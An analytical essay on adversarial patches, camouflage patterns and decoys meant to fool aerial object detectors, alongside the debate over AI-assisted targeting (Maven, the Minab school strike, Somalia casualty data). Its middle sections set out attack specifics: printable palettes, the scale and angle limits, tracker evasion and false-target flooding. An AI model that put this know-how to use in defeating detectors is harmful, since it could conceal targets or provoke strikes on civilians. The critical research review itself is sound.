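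One objection to RAND's results is that its patches were weak. Du and colleagues randomly varied size, angle and brightness while designing theirs. RAND did something similar for only one patch, designing it to tolerate being halved or doubled in size, and that patch did no better than the others. The RAND team trained each detector for one to eight hours on a single desktop computer. Du and colleagues' sheets also worked from 60 metres, about twice the height at which RAND's stopped working, though they were designed for that detector and site. The 100-foot limit therefore applies only to RAND's patches and camera. Hartnett and colleagues do not claim that every physical attack would fail, but they suspect that even a much better-funded attacker would struggle to make one work across a wide range of conditions.

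Zhang and colleagues go further, and estimate that an attacker facing surveillance from 25,000 feet would need patches at least as large as a football field. They do not show the calculation. With the drone's own camera, a four-foot sheet that works up to 100 feet would have to grow to 1,000 feet to work at 25,000. But high-flying aircraft carry longer lenses, and a sheet that covers half a truck's roof still covers half the roof in any picture sharp enough to show the truck. Zhang and colleagues' claim that very large patterns would suit only stationary targets is more convincing. Lian and colleagues' painted parking apron would be one example.

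### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a moving vehicle could be tracked even if their patches had worked. If a patch hid the vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames, better than anything they achieved, the detector would still find it in one frame out of every 100, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. They think a clever algorithm could build an accurate track from those detections.

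According to an endnote, the figure assumes that errors are uncorrelated, so a patch's failure in one frame does not affect its chance of failing in the next. If so, the chance of staying hidden for *n* frames is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which is about 5 per cent for ten seconds of video and one in 70 million for a minute. On that assumption, a patch that failed even occasionally could not hide anything from a drone that lingered.

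Real frames are not independent, because two pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. If a patch works in the first, it will very probably work in the second. Failures will tend to bunch when something changes, such as when the truck turns or the sun reflects off the sheet. If the average failure lasts 30 frames, the same 99 per cent means a one-second sighting every 100 seconds on average. At the extreme, the patch could hide 99 trucks out of 100 for the whole flight and fail to hide the other one at all.

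Bunched failures don't always help the attacker. Tracking software joins boxes from successive frames into the path of one object, and it usually ignores a box that appears only once, since many such boxes are false alarms. Suppose it needs detections in three consecutive frames to start a track. If the attack failed independently in 1 per cent of frames, that would happen about once in nine hours, but a one-second sighting would start a track immediately. With independent failures, RAND's clever algorithm would have to accept isolated boxes, and a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour would cover an average of 46 metres between them.

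An attacker's task is harder once the system is tracking an object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), a study of tracking for self-driving cars, considers a tracker that keeps a lost object's track for 60 frames, or two seconds. To make the tracker drop the object, a patch has to fool the detector in all 60 frames, which requires a success rate above 98.3 per cent. No earlier attack had come close to that rate. But an attack on the tracker's predictions as well as the detector needed to fool only two or three consecutive frames on average in the recorded driving videos.

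So the 3.3-second figure is a best case for one kind of algorithm, and RAND's 99 per cent is an assumption, because RAND's own sheets never hid the Jeep. A frame-by-frame record of a patched vehicle filmed from the air would do much to settle the question. Du and colleagues published only average scores for their videos, which do not show when the failures occurred.

### Tyres, paint and dummy aircraft

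Hartnett and colleagues think a designed pattern deserves attention only if it works at least as well as simpler tricks. For example, a sticker might make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, but putting a bag over the sign would do the same. Their own patches failed, and they did not compare them with any simple trick. The war in Ukraine has provided examples of cheap alternatives, but few measurements of how well they work.

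The best-known example is a Russian Tu-95 bomber that a satellite photographed in August 2023 with tyres laid over its wings and fuselage. It was at Engels-2, an air base some 300 miles from Ukraine that drones had attacked repeatedly. At about that time Ukraine was acquiring cruise missiles, including Storm Shadow, with infrared seekers that compare the scene ahead with a stored library of targets. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse such seekers.

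The transcript of the event, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), supports less than that. Moore gave tyres on a plane's wings as a classic unclassified example, saying that "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She did not mention any Russian aircraft, missile or test. She was discussing how slowly the military retrained its models, and said that if an update takes six months, the enemy can respond the next day by putting something else on the wings. Her remark is decent evidence that a US command considered improvised coverings a problem for its detectors, but it does little to show that tyres had ever saved a bomber.

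Russia also painted flat outlines of aircraft on the tarmac to deceive Ukrainian drones that use basic cameras to recognise aircraft by shape, according to The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that British defence intelligence had found painted fighters at Kirovskoe airfield in occupied Crimea and at least 12 other Russian bases. The British assessment was that Russian helicopters still regularly landed on the painted fighters, "completely undermining the deception attempt". The landings would help an analyst who studied the base over several days, but a drone that passed over once on a day without helicopters might still mistake the paintings for aircraft.

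Other measures included dummy aircraft with tyres on their wings, an outline of a submarine beside a real one, and warships with bows and sterns painted black to look smaller. Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs* reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence judged these would probably not reduce the number of aircraft shot down or ships sunk. But aircraft are shot down in flight, where tyres and painted tarmac make no difference, so the judgement is barely relevant to bombers parked at Engels-2. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggests that the warships' black paint, made to suppress infrared, was very likely meant to break up the outline that Storm Shadow uses to find its target.

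None of these officials gave a hit rate with and without the deception, and a seeker that matches stored images works differently from a detector trained on thousands of examples. Some American officers also doubt that crude decoys still work. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would waste money because an adversary's algorithms would discount it at once. He wanted decoys that imitated an aircraft's signature and the daily routine around it, which are not cheap.

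The examples support RAND's prediction about behaviour, since an air force with plenty to lose chose tyres and paint. They are less reassuring about the software. If a few dozen tyres can hide a bomber from detection, an attacker doesn't need an optimised pattern to defeat the detector.

### Finding the patch instead of the truck

A patch might also reveal the object it is meant to hide. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, working at the research arm of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies. He pasted ten published patches into satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches themselves. Some were Adhikari and colleagues' aircraft patches, and the rest were designed to hide people. On 1,029 test images, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means perfect precision and recall.

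If an army ran such a patch detector beside its vehicle detector, a patch that hid a truck from the vehicle detector would show up in the patch detector, and an analyst would have a reason to look there. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a blog post about the experiment, Van Etten concluded that patches so easy to find were not much of a concern.

He then tried to make stealthier patches. He designed 24 to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures, and made many of them partly transparent so that the vehicle showed through. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38. A patch detector trained on ten of them averaged 0.68 on all 24, so the patches were easier to detect than the uncovered vehicles had been. It scored about 0.75 on the ten it had trained on and 0.64 on the other fourteen. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles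 better but were easier to spot.

The patch detector largely missed two black-and-white patches, scoring only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. One of the two also cut vehicle detection to 0.25, the lowest figure in the study. Van Etten suggests that the detector missed them because they were grey and the training patches were coloured. But two of the ten training patches also have "gray" in their names, and the detector easily found several other grey patches that were not in its training set, so something else probably contributed. Van Etten leaves open how large a library of patches a defender would need.

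These tests all used edited images, and no printer can reproduce a patch that is 60 per cent transparent. The test images were also full of patches, whereas almost no real surveillance image would contain one. A patch detector that raised even a few false alarms per thousand images would add noticeably to analysts' work.

### Patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage

Van Etten's argument is strongest against patches that look out of place. Two groups have since designed clothing patterns that look more like what soldiers already wear.

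Researchers at Fraunhofer, a German applied-research organisation, presented *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) at a military communications conference. A Voronoi diagram starts from points scattered over a surface and gives each spot the colour of the nearest point, which produces angular patches similar to splinter camouflage. The researchers fixed the colours in advance, using palettes such as woodland, desert or night, and let the computer move only the 256 points, so every pattern it can produce has camouflage colours and camouflage-like shapes.

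Researchers dressed computer-generated people in patterns designed to fool a detector and tested whether YOLOv10 could detect them. With random arrangements of the same colours as a control, the detector's average precision was between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on the palette. With the designed patterns it fell to between 0.26 and 0.29, a loss of 0.32 to 0.43. The patterns also worked on detectors they were not designed for, with an average loss of 0.37 across versions 9 to 12 of YOLO. The least affected of these, a large version of YOLOv9, lost 0.18.

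The effect depends on getting the colours right. When the researchers kept the shapes but changed the palette, the patterns did no better than random ones. Changing the brightness of a single dark green restored about 0.17 of the detector's average precision. An army could not simply reprint a woodland design in desert colours, and fading, mud or poor dye might spoil a good one. The patterns also did little when pasted onto people as small squares instead of covering their clothes. Fraunhofer's researchers did not print any of the patterns, and they explicitly do not claim physical stealth. Their test pictures show people large and near the centre, which is very different from a view of a vehicle from above.

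The second group did print its design. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce clothing patterns for people whom drones might film, penalising patterns that strayed from military colours or a camouflage-like level of contrast. In simulation, a pattern designed against Faster R-CNN hid people from that detector in 93 per cent of cases, and one designed against YOLOv8 succeeded in 67 per cent. Against detectors they were not designed for, the two patterns succeeded in 14 to 96 per cent of cases. These rates count every person the detector missed, including any it would have missed in ordinary clothes.

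The study also bears on why RAND's patches failed. The computer rendered each person at several sizes during design, and without that step the success rate on Faster R-CNN fell from 93 to 59 per cent. A designer can therefore reduce sensitivity to scale, at least in simulation. However, the largest figure was only one and a half times the height of the smallest, and the simulated camera stayed between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal. At those angles, a drone 100 metres away along the ground would be no more than 32 metres up, so its view would be closer to that from a rooftop than to overhead imagery.

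In Yan and colleagues' physical test, a drone filmed one person wearing a printed shirt and trousers. They present the results only as a chart, with no plain outfit for comparison, and don't give the drone's height. They say the pattern also deceives human observers, but they measured how closely its colour matched the surroundings, which was 75 per cent with the penalties and 64 per cent without them.

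Neither group ran a patch detector on its designs, so nobody knows whether Van Etten's method would find them. A detector trained to flag splinter patterns would also flag soldiers in ordinary splinter camouflage, although an army might find that useful on a battlefield. Fang and colleagues' recoloured cars are still the better evidence on vehicles, though that evidence comes mostly from edited images.

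### False targets

RAND's conclusion covers only attacks that hide targets. Zhang and colleagues left out false positives because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. They acknowledge that an adversary who flooded the software with false targets would tie up the people who review them, perhaps until the operators had to ignore the system. But they argue that each wave of decoys would also give the defender new examples for retraining.

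The omission is odd given their own experiments, in which the patches were best at producing false objects. In the pasted images, the Humvee detector still found the Humvee but reported many false objects as well. The printed sheets also produced false objects in close-up phone pictures, but none in the drone pictures. Van Etten, too, left for later the question of whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make a detector report a full car park.

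A false target still has to get past an analyst, but its maker doesn't have to worry that the patch will look strange to the software's designers, because the false target is meant to attract attention. A patch detector would help the defender by flagging suspect detection boxes. But if the system automatically discarded every box that overlapped a patch, an adversary could hide a real truck by putting a patch on it.

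## The dispute over relying on AI to find targets

Targeting software can show an operator the wrong object even when no enemy has tried to deceive it. Most of the public argument about Maven in 2026 has concerned these ordinary mistakes. They also matter for adversarial patterns and decoys, because a false target planted by an enemy would pass through the same databases and hurried reviewers.

### What supporters argue

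American officials usually cite speed first when they argue for AI. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told a Senate committee in the spring that AI gives an advantage in "domain awareness, targeting cycles, you name it" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Schuyler Moore, while still at Central Command, said after a round of American strikes in 2024 that "the benefit that you get from algorithms is speed". Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He presented this as an achievement, but Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) includes the same figure among its reasons for alarm. If the 20-person cell of the 18th Airborne Corps had to approve every decision at that rate, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

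Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video statement during the war with Iran that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Newswav reported. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the key difference is between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven had drawn up courses of action for strike units in Iran, including the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Drawing up these options still counts as support as long as a person chooses among them.

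The claim that software reduces error has the least evidence behind it. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) makes a careful version of it. Its researchers reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to learn how civilians had been harmed, so that engineers could aim AI at specific causes. One cause was that nobody had noticed civilians in the area of fire, and a detector that searched the whole picture might spot them. This proposal is for software built to find civilians, whereas Maven's engineers built its detectors to find targets. Palantir says its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but offers no error rates to support this.

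### What critics argue

Few of the critics want to ban the software. In June, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the congressional armed services committees asking for safeguards "fully compatible" with rapid adoption. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance telling Air Force cadets that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". Officials and critics both accept that principle but disagree about how much human approval is worth when the software supplies the candidate targets and sets the pace.

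Airwars fears that the human in the loop becomes a "rubber stamp". It quotes an intelligence source from Israel's war in Gaza who described spending 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender had proposed, with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Lavender rated people by their apparent links to Hamas and did not search pictures for vehicles, so the example is evidence about reviewers under pressure and not about overhead detectors. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns more broadly that rushed deployment of untested AI could cause "excessive civilian harm", according to Wilkins in *The Military’s AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*.

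Critics also point to Maven's accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

These figures are at least two years old, and image models have improved a great deal since. They also combine errors with very different consequences. If the software misses a tank, the army loses a target, but if it labels a farm truck as a launcher, the driver may be killed. Supporters could fairly reply that the 84 per cent applies only to images somebody looks at, and that without Maven, the many images analysts have no time to open would not be searched at all.

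Livingstone also cites a more worrying Air Force test from 2021, in which an experimental targeting model was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, with a confidence rating of 90 per cent. Daniel Simpson, the general who disclosed the result, called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data. Raising the confidence threshold does little to screen out such a model's errors, because its wrong answers score as high as its right ones.

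On 16 September 2026 the critics put their case to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed "the erosion of meaningful human control" among its concerns. Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston each supplied a witness, but the Pentagon and Palantir did not. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

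### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials who say it killed at least 168 people, including over 100 children under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter.

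The Washington Post and outside experts reviewed satellite images and found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. In the Post's story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried on 11 March, a US official said the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error about the location. The New York Times reported that day that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault and that outdated targeting data might be the reason. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

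Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, relying on officials who knew the investigators' findings. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises it as a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some analysts had noticed the walls, the playground and the sports markings years earlier, but the information never reached the military's main targeting database. The Decoder reports that no one acted on a note identifying the site as a school.

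Officials and reporters broadly agree about the old record, but how far the software contributed is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said the base was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and had probably been on a list that Central Command maintains for years. They said the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. People would have reviewed the list again in the last day or two before the strike, and if a reviewer had noticed something odd, the usual next step was to have computer vision compare old and new satellite pictures. Nobody has said whether anyone asked for that comparison.

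Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search would have turned up the school. This is plausible because the school had its own website, but it is still a guess, since nobody is known to have run such a check. A detector trained to find vehicles and aircraft would not report a playground, so finding the school would have required different software or a person who asked the right question.

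Albergotti and Bloomberg can both be right. People let the database become outdated, and they may then have relied on fast software to process a target list that slower reviewers might have questioned. Livingstone reports that Maven helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. She also reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model embedded in Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. No published finding shows whether Claude drafted one for the school from the old record, but such a draft would have described a military base.

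In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that staff cuts contributed to the strike. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and the headline overstates the article, which lists AI as one of several causes. The cuts themselves are well documented, however. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up to prevent civilian casualties, went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to a report that The Intercept (2026) obtained. Politico put the reduction at about 90 per cent, somewhat more than those figures imply, and reported that Central Command's casualty assessment team had shrunk from ten people to one. Current and former staff of the wider civilian-protection programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the harm.

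The Pentagon has not published the full investigation, though members of Congress demanded its release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that month, in a story carried by the local station KEYT, that the military had not ordered the third stage of its usual post-strike review, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. So the public does not know which software handled the school's entry, what a reviewer saw on the screen, or how long that reviewer had. In September the United States had still not officially accepted responsibility (The Yeshiva World, 2026, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*).

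None of these accounts alleges an adversarial attack, such as Iran laying out a pattern, planting a decoy or tampering with an image at Minab. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Livingstone that it was "almost definitely" a strike on given coordinates. If so, the missile flew to a recorded location and no detector had to recognise anything.

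Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Some targeting experts want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person, The Decoder reports. Such a check might well have flagged the Minab site. But an enemy could exploit it by painting sports markings beside a barracks or adding a false entry to a public map, which could delay or prevent a strike on a real target.

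### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is one strike, and the only attempt to measure the effect of Maven's detectors on civilians across many strikes is Shabibi (2026), *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars that The Intercept published the same day as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It takes the date the software reached Somalia, December 2017, at an air base where US special forces were stationed, from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Shabibi compared the strikes and casualties that Airwars had recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after.

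Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. It collects and grades local reports of each incident, and its headline totals exclude deaths whose reporting it rates as weak, unless US forces have confirmed them. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the first two rows. The other figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article.

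| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. If the 153 later strikes had been as deadly on average as the earlier ones, they would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Shabibi notes that a programme meant to find more targets and speed up targeting would be expected to lead to more strikes, which would mean Maven partly caused the extra deaths even if each strike was no less accurate.

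The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), is weak evidence that the strikes changed. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap of this size roughly one time in four.

Strike policy also changed in March 2017, when President Trump signed a directive that declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and gave commanders more freedom to strike, as The War Horse recounts. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used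 it.

Amnesty International had blamed the looser rules as early as 2019. One of its cases, according to The Intercept (2019), was a strike on 12 November 2017 that killed three civilian men who had gone to work in their fields. The strike came after the directive but weeks before Maven arrived, so Airwars' comparison counts the men among the deaths "before" the AI, a period that includes about eight months of looser rules. If the rules were the main cause, harm should already have been rising between April and December 2017. Separate counts for the periods before, between and after those dates would help to distinguish the two explanations.

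It is also unclear how well Maven worked in Somalia. According to Manson's book, the first models were right less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. But engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they may have done best there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than other American wars of the time, which suggests that the team tolerated mistakes there.

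US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs these operations, counts far fewer civilian deaths. For the whole campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated 91 to 167 civilian deaths, of which US forces had confirmed five. In its *Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report*, AFRICOM attributes such differences partly to its access to classified information. AFRICOM also leaves out people it judges to have lost civilian status by joining the fighting. The Intercept (2020) reported that relaxed targeting standards may have led the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. If so, the 2017 directive would have increased civilian deaths while reducing the number officially counted.

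The comparison would be harder to repeat with today's software. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, although it had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December.

### A van in Syria and a student in Iraq

Shabibi's other case dates from the night in October 2019 when American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Three farm workers were driving home through the Syrian village of Barisha, about 300 metres away. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected the workers' vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The third, who goes by Barakat, lost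 his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

The detector correctly identified a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was in deciding who was inside, which the detector's box could not show. Better detection would not have changed that decision. If the detector had missed the vehicle, the men might have lived, because nobody would have known they were there. Shabibi's account of the software's role comes from Manson's book, and the military has not published a record that would confirm it.

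Airwars could not get such a record in a third case. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in western Iraq in February 2024, when American aircraft hit a parked car a few metres from him during strikes on more than 85 targets. Moore told Bloomberg that month that the military had used computer vision to find threats for those strikes. The Pentagon later acknowledged killing al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson for Central Command first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

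Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says none so far has examined the technology used to select the target.

### Ordinary error and deliberate deception

The cases suggest that the checks between a proposed target and a strike can fail even when evidence of a mistake is easy to see. The walls at Minab had been visible from space for a decade. An enemy using a decoy to draw a missile onto an empty shed, or onto a building full of civilians for propaganda, would have to get past the same checks, and the failure at Minab is some reason to think a good decoy could.

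The cases don't show how easily a pattern could fool a detector. The error at Minab was in a database, and at Barisha a person misread a correct detection. In Somalia, nobody outside the military knows what the detectors reported. The cases show even less about vehicles hidden from the software, because an investigation starts from a strike and a hidden truck doesn't lead to one.

There is a little evidence from Ukraine about deception in the field. Airwars reports that decoys, snow and dense foliage have hindered Maven there. Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". Neither source gives test data, and Matviyuk was describing Ukrainian drones, which run different software from Maven. Both accounts concern ordinary camouflage and decoys, which fits RAND's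 expectation that armies will choose the cheap methods.

High rates of ordinary error also make a deliberate attack hard to recognise. If a detector mislabels four objects in ten, an operator who sees one more wrong label has no reason to suspect that a printed sheet caused it. Investigators could look for one afterwards if the military kept the image, the model's label and its score for every strike. Central Command's answer about al-Rawi suggests that in 2024 it could not even tell which strikes had involved a model.

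## Does a printed pattern still work from altitude?

An operator can mistake a printed sheet's effect for an ordinary error only if the sheet still works at the camera's distance. Du and colleagues' sheets lowered a detector's scores from 60 metres, while RAND's stopped working above about 30 metres. Height alone explains little, because image sharpness also depends on the lens. A fair comparison has to determine how much of each pattern is lost between the design file and the sensor.

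### What disappears between the file and the sensor

A pattern loses some of its colour when it is printed. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera printed and scanned 216 colours spaced evenly across the range a computer can choose from. On average, the printed colours were 46 per cent less vivid than the ones requested. Shrestha and colleagues therefore let the computer use only colours that their printer had produced. The non-printability score in Du and colleagues' method is a rougher safeguard, because it relies on a standard list of colours that the attacker's printer may not match.

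The pattern also has to fit on something flat. In an edited image, a designer can paste one sheet across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, but nobody could lay that sheet on the real truck. Shrestha and colleagues therefore kept their two-metre-square decal to a single panel.

A pattern looks smaller from an angle for two reasons. From 60 degrees off the vertical, a flat decal looks half as long as it does from directly above. At the same height, the camera is also twice as far away, which halves both the decal's length and its width in the image. With the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, a two-metre decal fills about 36 by 36 pixels from 40 metres directly overhead. From the same height at 60 degrees off the vertical, it fills about 18 by 9 pixels, an eighth of the area.

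Sun, shade and glare then change the colours that are left, which is why designers vary the brightness at random.

The last loss is fine detail. The design file consists of small coloured squares called texels. If a decal has *R* texels along a side that is *s* metres long, and the camera's ground sample distance is *g* metres per pixel, the number of texels that fall along one side of an image pixel is

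*ρ* = *R* × *g* / *s*

Shrestha and colleagues used a design with 256 texels across two metres, viewed at 0.056 metres per pixel. Each pixel therefore covers a block of about 7 by 7 texels (256 × 0.056 / 2 ≈ 7), and the sensor records only their average. A fine red and green checkerboard would reach the detector as flat brown. The team blurred the design by a matching amount at every step so that it would not depend on texture the camera could not record.

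A satellite image at 0.30 metres per pixel loses far more detail. Each pixel covers about 38 texels per side, and the whole decal is about 7 pixels wide. Each pair of light and dark stripes needs at least two pixels, so at most three pairs fit across the decal. A more detailed file does not help, because it only puts more texels into each pixel.

### A simulated city seen from 20 to 60 metres

Shrestha and colleagues tested their decals in pictures from a game engine, which gave them the exact camera position for each picture. They rendered ten vehicles, ranging from hatchbacks to a box truck, in clear weather at three times of day, from eight directions and at angles from straight down to 70 degrees off the vertical. They designed the decals using 855 views of seven vehicles from almost directly above, and tested them on 2,534 views of the other three, a box truck and two pickups.

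They compared two decals that differed only in palette, one limited to evenly spaced screen colours and the other to colours their printer could produce. They designed each three times from different random starts. The tests covered eleven models, one of them with three different text prompts, for thirteen conditions in all:

- Six were segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture as vehicle, road and so on instead of drawing boxes.
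- Three came from CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that looks for whatever a text prompt describes.
- Four were object detectors.

The team had full knowledge of two of the models, the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet. The decals could affect the other nine only by transfer. An attack counted as a success if the model found the vehicle without the decal but not with it.

The results by height are for SegFormer-B0 and the decal with printable colours, seen from almost directly above. The pixel widths in the table follow from the simulated camera's specifications.

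| Height | Width of the decal in pixels | Views in which the model first found the vehicle | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75 to 47 | 68 | 0.691 |
| 30–40 m | 47 to 36 | 55 | 0.182 |
| 40–50 m | 36 to 28 | 60 | 0.067 |
| 50–63 m | 28 to 23 | 55 | 0.036 |

These rates amount to 47 successes in the lowest band and 2 in the highest. All the views show the same three vehicles, so the exact figures could easily differ for other trucks. The decline with altitude is better supported, since the rate fell from each band to the next. Across all heights, success also fell with viewing angle, from 0.289 within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light mattered less, with rates between 0.108 in the evening and 0.174 in the morning.

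A decal can also succeed here without hiding the whole vehicle, because a segmentation model counts as finding a vehicle only if the area it marks overlaps the true outline by at least half. In three successes that the paper illustrates, the model still marked part of the vehicle.

Printable colours were a smaller obstacle than the literature tends to assume. Compared with the screen-colour decal, the printable one did clearly better against three of the six segmentation models and clearly worse against CLIPSeg and two detectors. The team designed eleven more decals to find out why. Neither the number of colours nor their vividness explained the difference, but three random palettes matched on both had success rates of 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136. The particular hues evidently matter, for reasons that are still unknown.

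### Detectors and plain decals

The fall from 0.691 to 0.036 was for one segmentation model that the designers knew completely. The pattern barely affected detectors, which matter more for Maven, at any height. The plain decal in this table is the unoptimised cargo marking that the computer started from, at the same size.

| Detector | Plain decal | Designed, screen colours | Designed, printable colours | Plain decal's share of the designed rate |
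|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 64–67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 34–38% |
| FCOS | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.053 | 72–92% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 59–90% |

The net success rate (the designed decal's rate minus the plain decal's) never exceeded 0.026, even for RetinaNet. Shrestha and colleagues write that the plain decal accounts for half to nine tenths of the raw rates. Their figures support this for three of the detectors, but for Faster R-CNN the share is closer to a third.

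How much the designed pattern appears to help depends on the control. Against SegFormer-B0, the designed decal succeeded in 12.7 per cent of views, a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2 per cent, and the cargo marking in 0.1 per cent. The pattern therefore adds about 4.5 percentage points over the square, compared with 12.6 over the cargo marking. The paper gives no results by height for the grey square, so it is unclear how much of the 0.691 at low altitude a grey tarpaulin would have achieved. Hartnett and colleagues wanted this kind of comparison with a simple trick but did not make it.

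The study's largest net success, 0.596 against the segmentation model DeepLabv3, also deserves less weight, because the model found only 27 per cent of the vehicles before anyone covered them.

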